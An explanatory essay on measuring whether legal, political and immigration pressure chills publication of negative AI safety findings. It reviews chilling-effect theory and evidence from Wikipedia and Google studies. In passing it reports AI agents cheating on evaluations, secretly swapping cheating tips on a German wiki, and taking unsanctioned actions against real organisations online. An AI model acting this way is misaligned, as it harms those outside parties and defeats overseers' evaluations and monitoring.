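# Measuring how political and legal pressure chills publication of negative AI safety findings

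## What is being measured, and why it is hard to see

Researchers test AI systems for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and unintended behaviour. Some of their findings embarrass the company that built the system or a government that uses it. Companies can sue, and governments can cut grants or refuse visas, so a researcher who expects such a penalty may withhold a result or never look for it. How often this happens matters to anyone who judges the safety of AI from published research, because it is hard to tell from that research whether negative findings are rare or are going unreported. No known study has measured the effect directly in AI safety research. The existing evidence comes mostly from other fields, including public health and the study of social media, and applying it to AI safety first requires a clear definition of what to count.

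### Terms

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or work because they fear a penalty. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2025), describes it as "a cooling or inhibiting effect" that follows from a threat, whether of prosecution, surveillance or harassment. Self-censorship is a person's decision to withhold, soften or avoid something they would otherwise say or study. The two overlap, but self-censorship need not involve fear. *Self-censorship in academia*, a note by Kováts and Rónay for the Council of Europe, lists four kinds of motive: fear of sanctions, a belief that speaking out would change nothing, a wish to protect others, and personal gain, which includes avoiding extra work. Only the first produces a chilling effect. A scientist who admits to holding something back has therefore self-censored, but not necessarily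 out of fear.

A negative safety finding is a result unfavourable to an AI system or to those responsible for it. The clearest example is a failed evaluation. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios, such as planning a school shooting or a political assassination. Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. A chatbot counted as willing if it assisted in more than half of its tests, according to CCDH's slides on the website of Better Internet for Kids (2026).

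A failure report describes something that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. It also lists AISI's own lapses: some task prompts contained errors, AISI had not revisited its decision to allow open internet access as models grew more capable, and it did not monitor the agents as they worked. The finding was therefore unfavourable to AISI as well as to the models' developers.

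Critiques are harder to classify. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate and noted, among other things, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. But METR agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared. Anyone who sorts publications into negative and positive needs a rule for such mixed reviews before starting.

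None of these findings is a null result, which is a failure to detect any effect or difference. A null result can be favourable to the developer, as when evaluators look for sabotage by a model and find none, or unfavourable, as when a new safety filter makes no measurable difference in tests. Much of the research on the file drawer, meaning studies that were carried out but never published, concerns null results, so its figures cannot simply be used to estimate how many embarrassing findings go unpublished.

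There are three kinds of pressure at issue. Legal pressure is the threat of a lawsuit or prosecution. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a paper on protecting outside testers of AI systems, cites a report that over 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. Political pressure comes from officials or partisans who can take away money, contracts or reputation. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likens METR and other evaluators to a "censorship industry". *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) objects to the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic as unconstitutional. Immigration pressure is the threat of a refused visa, detention or deportation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* concerns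 a US policy of this kind aimed at technology researchers.

A researcher's exposure is how much any of these pressures could hurt them. Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, is a British national living in the United States (Khaleej Times, *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help*, 2026). The government can use immigration rules against him, but it could not use them against an American citizen who published the same chatbot tests.

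### Where a finding can disappear

The earliest losses happen when researchers choose a topic, and these leave the least evidence. *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation* (Matias, 2026) describes "Blake", an early-career computer scientist who works on online safety. Before publishing an article in 2025, Blake had to weigh the possibility of detention and deportation. Blake was about to look for a job, and employers in the field count international talks in hiring, but Blake stayed at home. Blake then shifted the focus of the research, so there is no manuscript of the work Blake would otherwise have done next.

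One survey measured how common such decisions were in another field. In 2003, critics in the US Congress and a conservative lobbying group attacked a set of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), most of them for research on sexual behaviour and drug use. Every grant kept its funding. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed the scientists who held these grants about three years after the attacks. Of the 82 who answered, 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them because the work seemed politically unviable.

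A researcher who keeps to the topic still needs access to the system. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal on METR's work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: "Their access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion". The article also shows how a study can lose findings once it is under way. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examined the incident on terms that OpenAI set. Their review covered roughly a week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. Because the terms kept this compromise out of view, the researchers had no findings about it to withhold.

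Authors choose which results to report, often for mundane reasons. In its evaluations, METR found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's public catalogue, includes 18 incidents from those evaluations, chosen because they seemed most interesting after a quick review. Nothing suggests that METR left out the rest out of fear, but an outsider who knew only the two totals might suspect it.

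About half of Kempner's respondents (51%) removed "red flag" words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later grant applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", one explained. Most thought the changes cosmetic, but they meant that a keyword search of the NIH database could no longer show whether research on these subjects had declined. A search for AI safety failures would likewise miss a paper that called one a "robustness gap".

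Authors can also leave out the name of the company or the source. METR's catalogue contains two incidents that companies shared on condition of anonymity, so readers learn about the failure but not whose system was involved. Blake is also a pseudonym. The information is still published in such cases, but nobody can use it to press the company responsible or check the account with the source.

The last stage is release, where a completed finding may be delayed for months or never leave the organisation. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies never reported or never caught.

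### Other reasons for silence

A case at OpenAI shows how little an outsider can infer from silence alone. For about two months in 2026, the company's agents used a nearly abandoned German wiki as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. According to Nolan, unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed anyone, but the employees' complaint was about executives. It also said that the episode resembled cases it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for reporting them. Either pressure on staff or an ordinary judgement that the case added nothing new could explain the weeks of silence.

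Trade secrets also make it hard to tell why a finding is missing, because an evaluator who works inside a company sees confidential material and agrees to leave some of it out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. That is useful, but readers have to take it on trust, because they cannot see whether a passage was removed to protect a design or to keep a client happy.

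Some results are dangerous to publish. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards may help attackers more than it helps the people repairing them, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) examines whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. Such caution can delay a finding or keep it from being published at all. AISI notified GitHub, where its agents had misbehaved, and worked with it to clean up what they had left there before publishing anything. Anyone who had heard rumours in the meantime could have mistaken the delay for reluctance. A frightened researcher also has good reason to cite public safety, because it sounds better than fear. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) identifies both self-protection and concern for others among scientists' main motives for suppressing research,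 and one person can have both.

Doubts about quality are perhaps the hardest to separate from fear. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, and another team with so few might sensibly have waited for more. But a researcher who expects a lawsuit will also want more runs, and may sincerely believe that the data are the problem. Clark and colleagues describe an experiment on ethics boards that shows how a stated concern about quality can hide another motive. The boards more often rejected proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. They gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but applied them inconsistently, which could be seen only by comparing proposals that differed in one respect.

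Journals also filter findings, because editors look for novelty and interest, which Clark and colleagues count among the ambiguous criteria in scientific decisions. A study showing that a chatbot fails slightly more often than its predecessor may be rejected until its author gives up, and colleagues then see only that an unfavourable result went unpublished. The preference for striking results also makes a spectacular failure easier to publish, which could partly conceal a chilling effect on findings of that kind.

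### The quantity sought

Asking people for their motives does not fully solve the problem. Kempner counted a change as self-censorship only if the scientist attributed it to the controversy. She warned that people may misremember their reasons and that her study could not establish cause. Kováts and Rónay add that self-censorship can become unconscious. Courts have also been skeptical of claimed chilling effects. Penney recalls that in 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed those attributed to government surveillance as "self-inflicted injuries" that were too "subjective" and "speculative".

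A comparison of publication rates avoids the question of motive. Let p be the share of completed studies that reach publication. For negative and positive findings, with and without a threat, the chill specific to negative findings is:

[p(neg, no threat) − p(neg, threat)] − [p(pos, no threat) − p(pos, threat)]

In a hypothetical example, researchers publish 60% of negative findings and 80% of positive ones when there is no threat. Under a threat, the rates fall to 45% and 75%. The rate falls by 15 percentage points for negative findings and 5 for positive ones, so the chill specific to negative findings is 10 percentage points.

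The subtraction is meant to remove whatever affects both kinds of finding, such as slower journals or a shortage of money for writing up. This is the logic of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. It assumes that, without the threat, both rates would have moved by the same amount. If the threat frightened some researchers out of publishing anything on AI safety, part of the 5-point fall in positive findings is also a chilling effect, and the formula wrongly subtracts it. The formula also misses softened wording, because a paper with its sharpest sentence deleted still counts as published.

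The formula's largest omission is the effect of a threat on which topics researchers choose to study. Using the same invented rates, suppose that without a threat researchers complete 100 studies with negative findings and publish 60 of them. With the threat, they complete only 80 and publish 36, at the lower rate of 45%. Published negative findings have fallen by 24, or 40%, but the formula still gives 10 points because its rates cover only completed studies. If all 100 studies had gone ahead, 45 would have been published at the lower rate, so that rate accounts for 15 of the missing papers, and the studies that never began account for the other nine.

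A strong threat could even reverse the sign of the result. Suppose it drives away every cautious researcher, leaving 50 negative studies by bolder researchers, who publish 70% of them. Only 35 papers appear, down from 60, but the formula gives (60 − 70) − (80 − 75), or minus 15 points, as if the threat had encouraged publication.

Counts of published papers alone cannot distinguish a chilling effect from a real improvement in AI safety. If the earlier case of 80 negative studies also includes 100 positive ones, with or without the threat, the threat lowers the negative share of published papers from 43% (60 of 140) to 32% (36 of 111). But the share would also be 32% with no threat, and with publication rates still at 60% for negative studies and 80% for positive ones, if AI systems had become safer and only 78 of 200 studies had found something bad. Telling the two explanations apart requires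 knowing how many studies researchers began. Where researchers register studies in advance, the register supplies part of that number, but it omits topics abandoned before registration.

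## Why threats might silence researchers, and why they might not

Theories of the chilling effect differ on why a threat changes what people say, and this affects whose work a study should cover and for how long after the threat. In the oldest developed theory, which comes from law, silence is a sensible response to risk.

### Fear of legal error

Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the account that most lawyers still use. Laws against harmful speech, such as libel, also deter people whose speech is lawful, because they cannot be sure that a court will agree with them. Statutes contain vague words, courts make mistakes, and even a defendant who wins may face a large legal bill. Besides fines and prison, Schauer counted the loss of a government benefit as a feared penalty, which could cover a cancelled research grant.

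The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 1964, in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a case about an Alabama libel law. The Court feared that critics of officials would hold back true criticism out of "doubt whether it can be proved in court" or because proving it would cost too much.

Schauer called the theory "just a branch of decision theory", and a simple rule captures the idea. A researcher publishes only if:

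B > p × L + W

Here B is what the researcher gains by publishing, p is the probability of a penalty, and L is the size of that penalty. W measures the researcher's worry as the amount they would pay, beyond the average loss, to be rid of the risk.

Suppose publishing a finding carries a 1% risk of a $500,000 legal bill. The average loss, p × L, is $5,000. If publication is worth $8,000 to the researcher, the average loss alone wouldn't deter them. But if they own $600,000 and would find every halving of that sum equally painful, they would pay about $10,700 to escape the risk. That is about $5,700 above the average loss (W) and more than publication is worth to them, so they wouldn't publish. For a rich university facing the same bill, W would be almost zero, so it would publish.

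B counts only the researcher's own gain, so a finding that would save the public $1 million does not change the calculation. A small private risk can therefore stop a researcher from publishing a result of great public value.

Vague law strengthens the chilling effect by raising p or W. A researcher who cannot tell whether a rule covers the work might put the risk at 2%, and the average loss of $10,000 alone would then exceed the benefit. Vagueness can also make people less cautious. *Legal Error*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Law & Economics, gives the example of drivers who do not know exactly what speed a court will consider careless. They have a reason to slow down, since extra care makes liability less likely, and a reason to speed up, since a careless driver may escape liability. The result is generally excess caution unless the courts' errors vary widely. By the same logic, if an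 official might punish researchers whatever they write, toning down a paper gives them little protection, though leaving the field might still protect them.

### Doing what others seem to expect

Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that people rarely behave like this. Most do not know the law well enough to estimate a penalty, and research on criminal punishment finds that its deterrent effect is often "modest to negligible". Fear of legal harm also cannot easily explain Penney's own finding that people read fewer Wikipedia articles about terrorism after the 2013 revelations of US surveillance, since reading them was legal.

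However, the evidence from criminal punishment may be a poor guide to how researchers respond to threats. A scientist who has spent a year on a paper and then receives a letter from a company's lawyers knows about the threat and has time to take advice. Deciding whether to publish is then much closer to the deliberate choice that Schauer described.

Penney instead describes a chilling effect as a form of conformity. People who are unsure what is allowed, or who think someone may be watching, do what they believe others would do. Penney draws on a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but appeared to move. People on their own gave widely varying answers, while people in groups of three tended to converge on a shared answer and kept to it when later tested alone.

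A researcher who does not know how a company will react to criticism might follow colleagues' example. If they leave the company's name out of their papers, the researcher may do so too, without estimating the risk of a lawsuit. Conformity therefore changes what people publish as well as how much. It can also encourage criticism in a field where publishing failures is normal.

*We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's 2025 book, lists four factors that strengthen a chilling effect: observation, uncertainty, a threat aimed at the person, and the power of whoever makes it. Several threats together have a stronger effect than one alone. In an earlier study, Penney asked internet users how they would respond to different threats. A new statute on online speech deterred them least, surveillance more, and a legal threat sent to them personally most.

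That ordering supports the theory, although it is based on what people said they would do. Penney's "chilling effects curve" adds little, because it is a quadratic fitted to answers at three levels of threat, and a quadratic can pass through any three points. Some of the supporting psychology is also disputed. Penney cites experiments in which people behaved better when shown a picture of watching eyes, but notes that attempts to replicate the effect on donations have had mixed results.

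### How silence spreads

Matias, of Cornell University, describes three ways political threats change science. One is intimidation, the direct fear that led Blake to stay at home and change topic. Another is peer influence, where researchers see colleagues hiding or changing their work, conclude that this is now normal, and adjust their own.

An invented example, of a kind the sociologist Mark Granovetter made well known in 1978, shows how far one person's silence could spread. At first, five researchers all publish critical findings about AI companies, and each can see the other four doing so. One would publish alone. Another would publish only if at least one other person did, and the remaining three need at least two, three and four others.

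Then a company threatens the researcher who would have published alone, and that person stops. The remaining four now each see only three others publishing, so the one who needs four stops too. The remaining three each see two others, so the one who needs three stops. This continues until nobody publishes, although the company threatened only one of them.

If the most cautious researcher needs only three others to keep publishing instead of four, the collapse doesn't happen, and the threat silences one person instead of five. Two research communities could therefore look almost identical and still react very differently to the same lawsuit. This is a reason to be careful when applying results from public health or social media research to AI safety.

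Matias's remaining mechanism is selection. Researchers who skip conferences or abandon projects because of threats look less productive to hiring and promotion committees than rivals whose subjects attracted no threats, so the rivals get the jobs. This can happen even if nobody on the committee is afraid or knows about the threats. Over time, Matias argues, senior posts go to people who were "lucky, clueless, or compliers", and the effect can last a generation. Researchers who keep a low profile also increase the risk for those who do not.

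Matias bases this argument on how academic careers work and does not measure the size of the effect, which would be hard to do even in a single case. Blake has missed out on opportunities since the US policy began, and Matias suspects Blake cannot tell whether intimidation or selection is the reason.

### Reasons for doubt

Kendrick, in *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* (2013), argues that courts rely on chilling effects without knowing how large they are. American libel law protects some false statements, depending on the speaker's state of mind, and the usual justification is that this gives "breathing space" to people with something true to say. To apply this justification, courts must guess how much true speech a stricter law would suppress and how much of that speech the protective rule would preserve, because both depend on what speakers would have done in circumstances that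 never arose.

Kendrick reviewed evidence including data on lawsuits, interviews, surveys and economic models and, according to Penney, found the empirical basis for chilling effects "flimsy". She does not deny that these effects exist, and thinks the law should take account of them. But she argues that a plausible intuition that they exist cannot settle which legal rule to choose. Similarly, in AI safety, proof that a company threatened a researcher does not show how many findings are missing.

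Other sceptics point to how much people still say. Penney quotes the legal scholar Eric Posner, who asked in 2013 whether Americans had become less politically active during 12 years of growing surveillance, and thought all the evidence suggested the opposite. Someone could similarly argue that threats aren't silencing researchers, because METR, AISI and CCDH keep publishing embarrassing findings about AI.

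Penney answers that people may keep talking but say tamer things. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If silence, mild criticism and, in some groups, extreme speech can all be signs of a chilling effect, almost any pattern fits. Researchers can test this answer only if they decide beforehand what would count as tamer, such as leaving out a company's name.

Threats may also provoke speech. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel a freedom is under threat want it more and try to restore it, a response he called reactance. A researcher who receives a legal threat might decide the finding must be important, or publish to show the company cannot bully critics. The threat would then raise B as well as p in the rule above.

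Reactance could hide a chilling effect in the total number of papers. Suppose a threat leads 20 researchers to withhold a paper each and provokes 15 others to publish one they would otherwise have left unfinished. The total falls by only five, but the subjects covered may change a good deal. A researcher who could lose a visa may be furious and still keep quiet, so reactance should be most visible among people with secure jobs, citizenship or good lawyers.

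### When deterrence is useful

Some of what a threat prevents is no loss. Schauer distinguished the harmful chilling of lawful speech from the "benign" deterrence of conduct that the law is right to forbid, but one rule usually produces both. When courts require less evidence, they deter more harmful acts but also chill more good ones, a trade-off that Kaplow (2011) models in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*.

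A rule against publishing ways to attack AI systems would involve the same trade-off. Suppose it stops two publications that would each have helped attackers do $1 million of damage, but also deters researchers from publishing five safety papers worth $300,000 each to the public. The rule prevents $2 million of harm at a cost of $1.5 million. If it deterred researchers from publishing eight such papers, the cost would be $2.4 million and the rule would do more harm than good.

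Researchers can often separate the useful parts of a finding from the dangerous ones. The public can still learn most of what it needs to know from a paper that reports how often a safeguard fails but omits the exact prompt that defeats it. Omitting the failure rate too would be a much greater loss. A study that treated both omissions as the same kind of self-censorship would exaggerate the damage.

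Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, observes that people who fear physical harm from a speaker say less or express themselves differently, so a law that deters threats against researchers could lead to more published research. Penney suggests judging a chilling effect partly by its source, and considers one caused by a democratically enacted law more acceptable than one caused by an unaccountable company.

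### What each account predicts

The table lists what a study should find if each theory is right. Most entries are inferences, because these theories were not written with AI researchers in mind.

| Account | Who changes their behaviour? | Do vague rules deter more? | Does the effect fade when the threat ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of legal error (Schauer) | Those with most to lose and least legal support | Yes, unless the rule is so erratic that caution is pointless | Yes, once people believe that the danger has passed |
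| Conformity (Penney) | Those who receive personal threats, and those who think silence is expected | Only weakly, if the rule is a general statute | Slowly, as expectations change |
| Peer influence and selection (Matias) | Also colleagues who face no threat, and later generations | No clear prediction | Only partly, because hiring decisions and career changes remain |
| Reactance (Brehm) | Secure researchers, who publish more | No clear prediction | Yes, and the extra publications stop too |

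A threat can silence researchers it wasn't aimed at, which creates a problem for any comparison between threatened and unthreatened researchers. In the example of the five researchers, the company threatened only one, but all five fell silent. A study that compared the threatened researcher with the other four afterwards would find no difference and might conclude that the threat had no effect.

Schauer and Penney disagree more directly about vague rules. Penney expects a typical statute to have little chilling effect, partly because people often do not know about it. Penney also cites experiments by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel in which vague law let people interpret their obligations in their own favour. A safe harbor, which replaces uncertainty with a stated promise, would be a useful test. If fear of legal error is the main cause of silence, publication should increase soon after researchers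 learn of the promise. If conformity matters more, little may change until well-known colleagues start to use the safe harbor.

How researchers behave after a threat ends could provide another test, but the result would be harder to interpret. According to Matias, a federal court temporarily blocked the policy that worried Blake in July 2026. If researchers remain quiet, they may be following a new norm, or they may reasonably expect the policy to return. Selection could also keep findings unpublished, even after a permanent court victory. If the one researcher who was willing to publish alone has left the field by then, the other four will still be waiting for someone to go first.

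## Experiments and natural experiments on online behaviour

The most detailed measurements of chilling effects concern ordinary internet users, because websites record what people read and search for. Many of these studies use the events of 6 June 2013, when the Guardian and the Washington Post published documents about the mass collection of phone and internet data, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The publication gave people reason to think that someone might be watching what they did online. A natural experiment is a study that compares people's behaviour using an outside event like this instead of random assignment.

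### Wikipedia after the Snowden revelations

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) studied traffic to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles, including those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks. Penney matched the articles to terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Readers opened these articles 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014.

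To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney recruited 415 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 on how private it was, whether looking it up might get them into trouble with the government, and whether they would delete their browser history afterwards. They also rated whether they would avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. Ratings on this last question averaged 2.62, higher than on the others but below the midpoint of 3, so the raters saw the topics as only mildly sensitive.

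Average monthly views fell by 19% after the revelations, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. But a simple comparison of averages can mislead. If views had been falling steadily for two years, the later average would be lower even if nothing had happened in June 2013. An interrupted time series deals with this by fitting one trend line before the event and another after it. Penney's equation is:

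Yt = β0 + β1 × time + β2 × intervention + β3 × postslope + εt

Yt is the number of views in month t. β0 is the starting level, and β1 is the monthly growth before the event. "Intervention" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so β2 measures the sudden jump or drop. "Postslope" is 0 before the event and then counts the months since, so β3 measures how much the monthly growth changed. εt is the variation that the two lines don't explain.

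With all 48 articles included, the equation gave an immediate drop of 995,085 views, or 31% of what the earlier trend predicted for June 2013. The page on Hamas distorted this result. It normally drew about 72,000 views a month, but it drew 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Hamas and Israel were fighting in Gaza.

For the other 47 articles, the baseline was about 2,289,000 views a month (β0), and views grew by about 41,400 a month (β1) before June 2013. June was the 18th month, so the earlier trend predicted 2,289,000 + 18 × 41,400, or about 3.03 million views. The estimated drop was about 694,000 views (β2 ≈ −694,000), or 23% of that prediction. The monthly trend also fell by about 67,500 (β3 ≈ −67,500), so views went from growing by 41,400 a month to shrinking by 26,100.

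These percentages come from Penney (2018), *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, a statement for a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought against the NSA. The 2016 article divides the same drops by the actual views in May 2013, which gives slightly higher figures of over 30% with the Hamas article and just under 25% without it.

### How much of the drop was fear?

The biggest problem with Penney's study is that it counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to mobile devices, as *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, pointed out. Desktop views of an article could therefore fall even if as many people were reading it as before. Penney argued in the 2016 article that the fall could not be a general trend, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole kept growing after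 June 2013. But this compares desktop views of the terrorism articles with combined desktop and mobile views of the whole site.

Much of the contrast disappeared when Penney's declaration compared desktop views of the terrorism articles with desktop views of English Wikipedia as a whole. Desktop views of the whole site also dropped by 16% in June 2013 and went from growth to decline. The terrorism articles still did worse, with a drop 7 percentage points larger and a later loss of about 1.1% of their views a month, against roughly 0.3% for the whole site.

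Penney also controlled for general desktop traffic in the regression, which left a drop of 20%. However, Penney found no correlation between that traffic and views of the terrorism articles, and a regression gives little weight to a control unrelated to the outcome. The regression would then still attribute most of the June drop to surveillance, even if part of it had the same cause as the drop across the site. An effect of around 7 points is a safer estimate than 20% or 31%.

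The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. The equation implies that by August 2014 the 47 articles had lost about 45% of the views they would otherwise have had. This estimate assumes that their desktop readership would have kept growing at its old pace for another 14 months, even though desktop readership of the whole site had stopped growing.

The season may matter too, since views will dip every June if students use Wikipedia less once classes end. Penney maintains in the declaration that the study period was long enough to control for seasonal changes, but the equation has no term for the time of year, and the data from before the revelations include only one June.

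Penney also examined three groups of articles that surveillance should not affect: 25 on domestic security, 34 on infrastructure such as bridges, and 26 of the most popular on the site. None showed a statistically significant drop. This supports Penney's explanation, but less than it first appears to, because the infrastructure articles were a poor guide to the general trend. Their views fell by only 2% in a month when views of the whole site fell by about 15%.

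The security articles are harder to interpret. After Penney removed two outliers, views of the rest fell by about 19%, compared with 26% for the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles. Only the 26% drop was statistically significant, but that does not show that the difference between the two drops was significant. Correcting for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, supports Penney's case because it reduced the drop to 7% for security articles but left it at 25% for terrorism articles.

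Salzberg, the US government's expert in the lawsuit, also argued in *Salzberg Declaration* that the comparison articles were inappropriate controls, and objected that no data tied the drop to the surveillance programme at issue or showed that the drop lasted beyond 2014. Penney (2019) called Salzberg's analysis flawed in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, and Salzberg (2019) restated the criticisms in *Second Salzberg Declaration*. Which programme frightened readers matters a good deal to the lawsuit, but much less to whether surveillance deters people at all.

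### Google searches

Penney's design built on an earlier study of Google searches. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) collected data on 282 search terms in 11 countries from before and after the revelations. Independent raters scored the terms for sensitivity, so the two could compare terms that might interest the government, terms that might embarrass the searcher in front of a friend, and neutral terms. A 2017 version covered 41 countries and 523,340 observations.

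The effect was small. US searches for terms that might interest the government fell by about 5% in the first version, according to Tucker's summary in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), and by 4% in the 2017 version, according to Penney's declaration. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (StatsChat, 2014), a statistics blog post, called the change "small but definite" and the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Searches for personally sensitive terms also fell, so people may have worried about their privacy in general as well as about the government.

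Google publishes each term's share of all searches, scaled from 0 to 100. This share does not change when all searches rise or fall together, so it avoids one of the problems with the Wikipedia counts. But it can fall just because people searched more for other things, and it does not measure how many searches disappeared.

Some of those searches may have moved elsewhere. Rosso and colleagues (2020) found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, rose sharply from June 2013. People who switched were reacting to surveillance, but they may have read the same things as before. The effect may also have been brief. Sören Preibusch, who studied the search engine Bing and the anonymity tool Tor, found that changes in privacy behaviour "faded quickly", as Penney acknowledges.

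Tucker and Marthews argue in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017) that such studies let governments move from asking whether surveillance has a chilling effect to asking what to do about it. A small effect on searches seems well supported, but its size and duration are much less certain, and any sensible policy would depend on both.

### Randomised experiments

Random assignment removes many of these doubts, because phones and school holidays affect both groups alike. In an experiment Elizabeth Stoycheff published in 2016, some participants saw terms of agreement warning that others might intercept their online activity. According to Penney's declaration, the warning made them less likely to express political views, especially if they thought those views were unpopular. In 2023 Stoycheff showed 540 Americans website notices about either surveillance or content moderation.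 Both notices provoked negative feelings, but only the surveillance notice had a chilling effect.

*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea over a longer period and with a more representative sample. "Dataveillance" is their term for the continuous, automated collection and analysis of people's digital traces. They recruited internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for what they described as a study of online news, and analysed data from the 827 who completed at least 12 of its 19 prompts over six weeks.

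At each prompt, a participant saw a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. There was a 70% chance that both mentioned data collection; otherwise neither did. For one topic, the control article described new abortion bans in US states, while the treatment article described women who deleted period-tracking apps because they feared someone would use their data against them under such a ban. Participants then answered questions about how comfortable they were with three online activities.

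The researchers randomized what each person saw at each prompt, so they could compare the same person's responses across prompts. They also tested whether people who saw more surveillance content over the whole study were less comfortable than those who saw less.

| Activity | What counted as comfort | Effect within the same person | Difference between people, by total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
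| Sharing an opinion | A rating from 1 to 5 | −0.17 points | −0.42 points, not significant (p = 0.11) |
| Searching for information | Saying yes and pasting in a link | Odds multiplied by 0.87 | −0.19 in the share of prompts (p = 0.03) |
| Disclosing personal information | Answering a personal question instead of declining | Odds multiplied by 0.77 | −0.03 in the share of prompts, not significant (p = 0.39) |

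All three within-person effects were statistically significant but small. If half of all participants were comfortable searching for a topic, an odds ratio of 0.87 would reduce that share to about 47%. The effect on sharing opinions was about half the size of the 0.36-point gap between men and women.

The model also implies that the effect on opinion sharing varied between people, from about −0.50 to +0.17. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, roughly one person in six became more comfortable after reading about surveillance. Festic and colleagues report rare cases of such a "warming effect" and suggest reactance as the cause. But they also write that they could not find a group of participants without a chilling effect, which is hard to reconcile with that range.

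The weak between-person results do not rule out a cumulative effect. Everyone had the same 70% chance of seeing surveillance content at each prompt, so most people saw it a similar number of times, often at about 13 of 19 prompts. The table's last column compares someone who always saw such content with someone who never did, and hardly anyone was close to either extreme. For opinion sharing, the plausible range runs from about −0.9 to +0.1 points, which is compatible with a large cumulative effect or none.

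It is also unclear why comfort with sharing opinions fell. The treatment hardly changed how watched people felt. Their average score was 3.77 out of 5 after surveillance content and 3.69 otherwise, and the estimated effect was only 0.04 points. Comfort fell by about four times as much. The questions about being watched were general, so they may have missed worries about a particular topic. Or the articles may have reduced comfort by describing a specific harm, as the one about period-tracking apps did. That would be closer to Schauer's fear of a penalty than to a vague sense of surveillance.

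The researchers also dropped two topics, online grooming and household electricity, because the treatment had not made people feel more watched. Choosing topics by their results could bias the findings slightly towards showing an effect.

The main limitation is that the opinion question measured how comfortable participants would feel about posting, not whether they posted. The other two measures came closer to measuring behaviour, because participants had to paste a link or answer a question, but they did so for a university they trusted. The researchers later held focus groups with 33 participants, some of whom believed that they held back more in everyday life. The true effect may therefore be larger, though by then the participants knew what the study was about and had seen their own results.

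### Studies that found little

Other studies, which Festic and colleagues summarise, found weak effects or none. Maaß and colleagues (2024) studied Germany's NetzDG, a law meant to reduce hate speech on social media. They compared more than 7 million Facebook comments from before and after the law took effect, posted on ten pages run by political parties and media outlets. The share of deleted comments rose slightly for two months, but neither the number of comments nor their tone suggested self-censorship. The law fines platforms, so commenters had little new to fear. Schauer's and Penney's theories would both predict little effect from such a law.

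Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after the introduction of a national security law that threatened speakers themselves, and found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. People who opposed the government feared the law more. Those who feared it managed their privacy more carefully, which was associated with more political engagement, so they may have found a safer way to keep talking. However, the results would miss anyone too frightened to keep answering surveys about politics, and some respondents may have concealed that they had stopped saying certain things.

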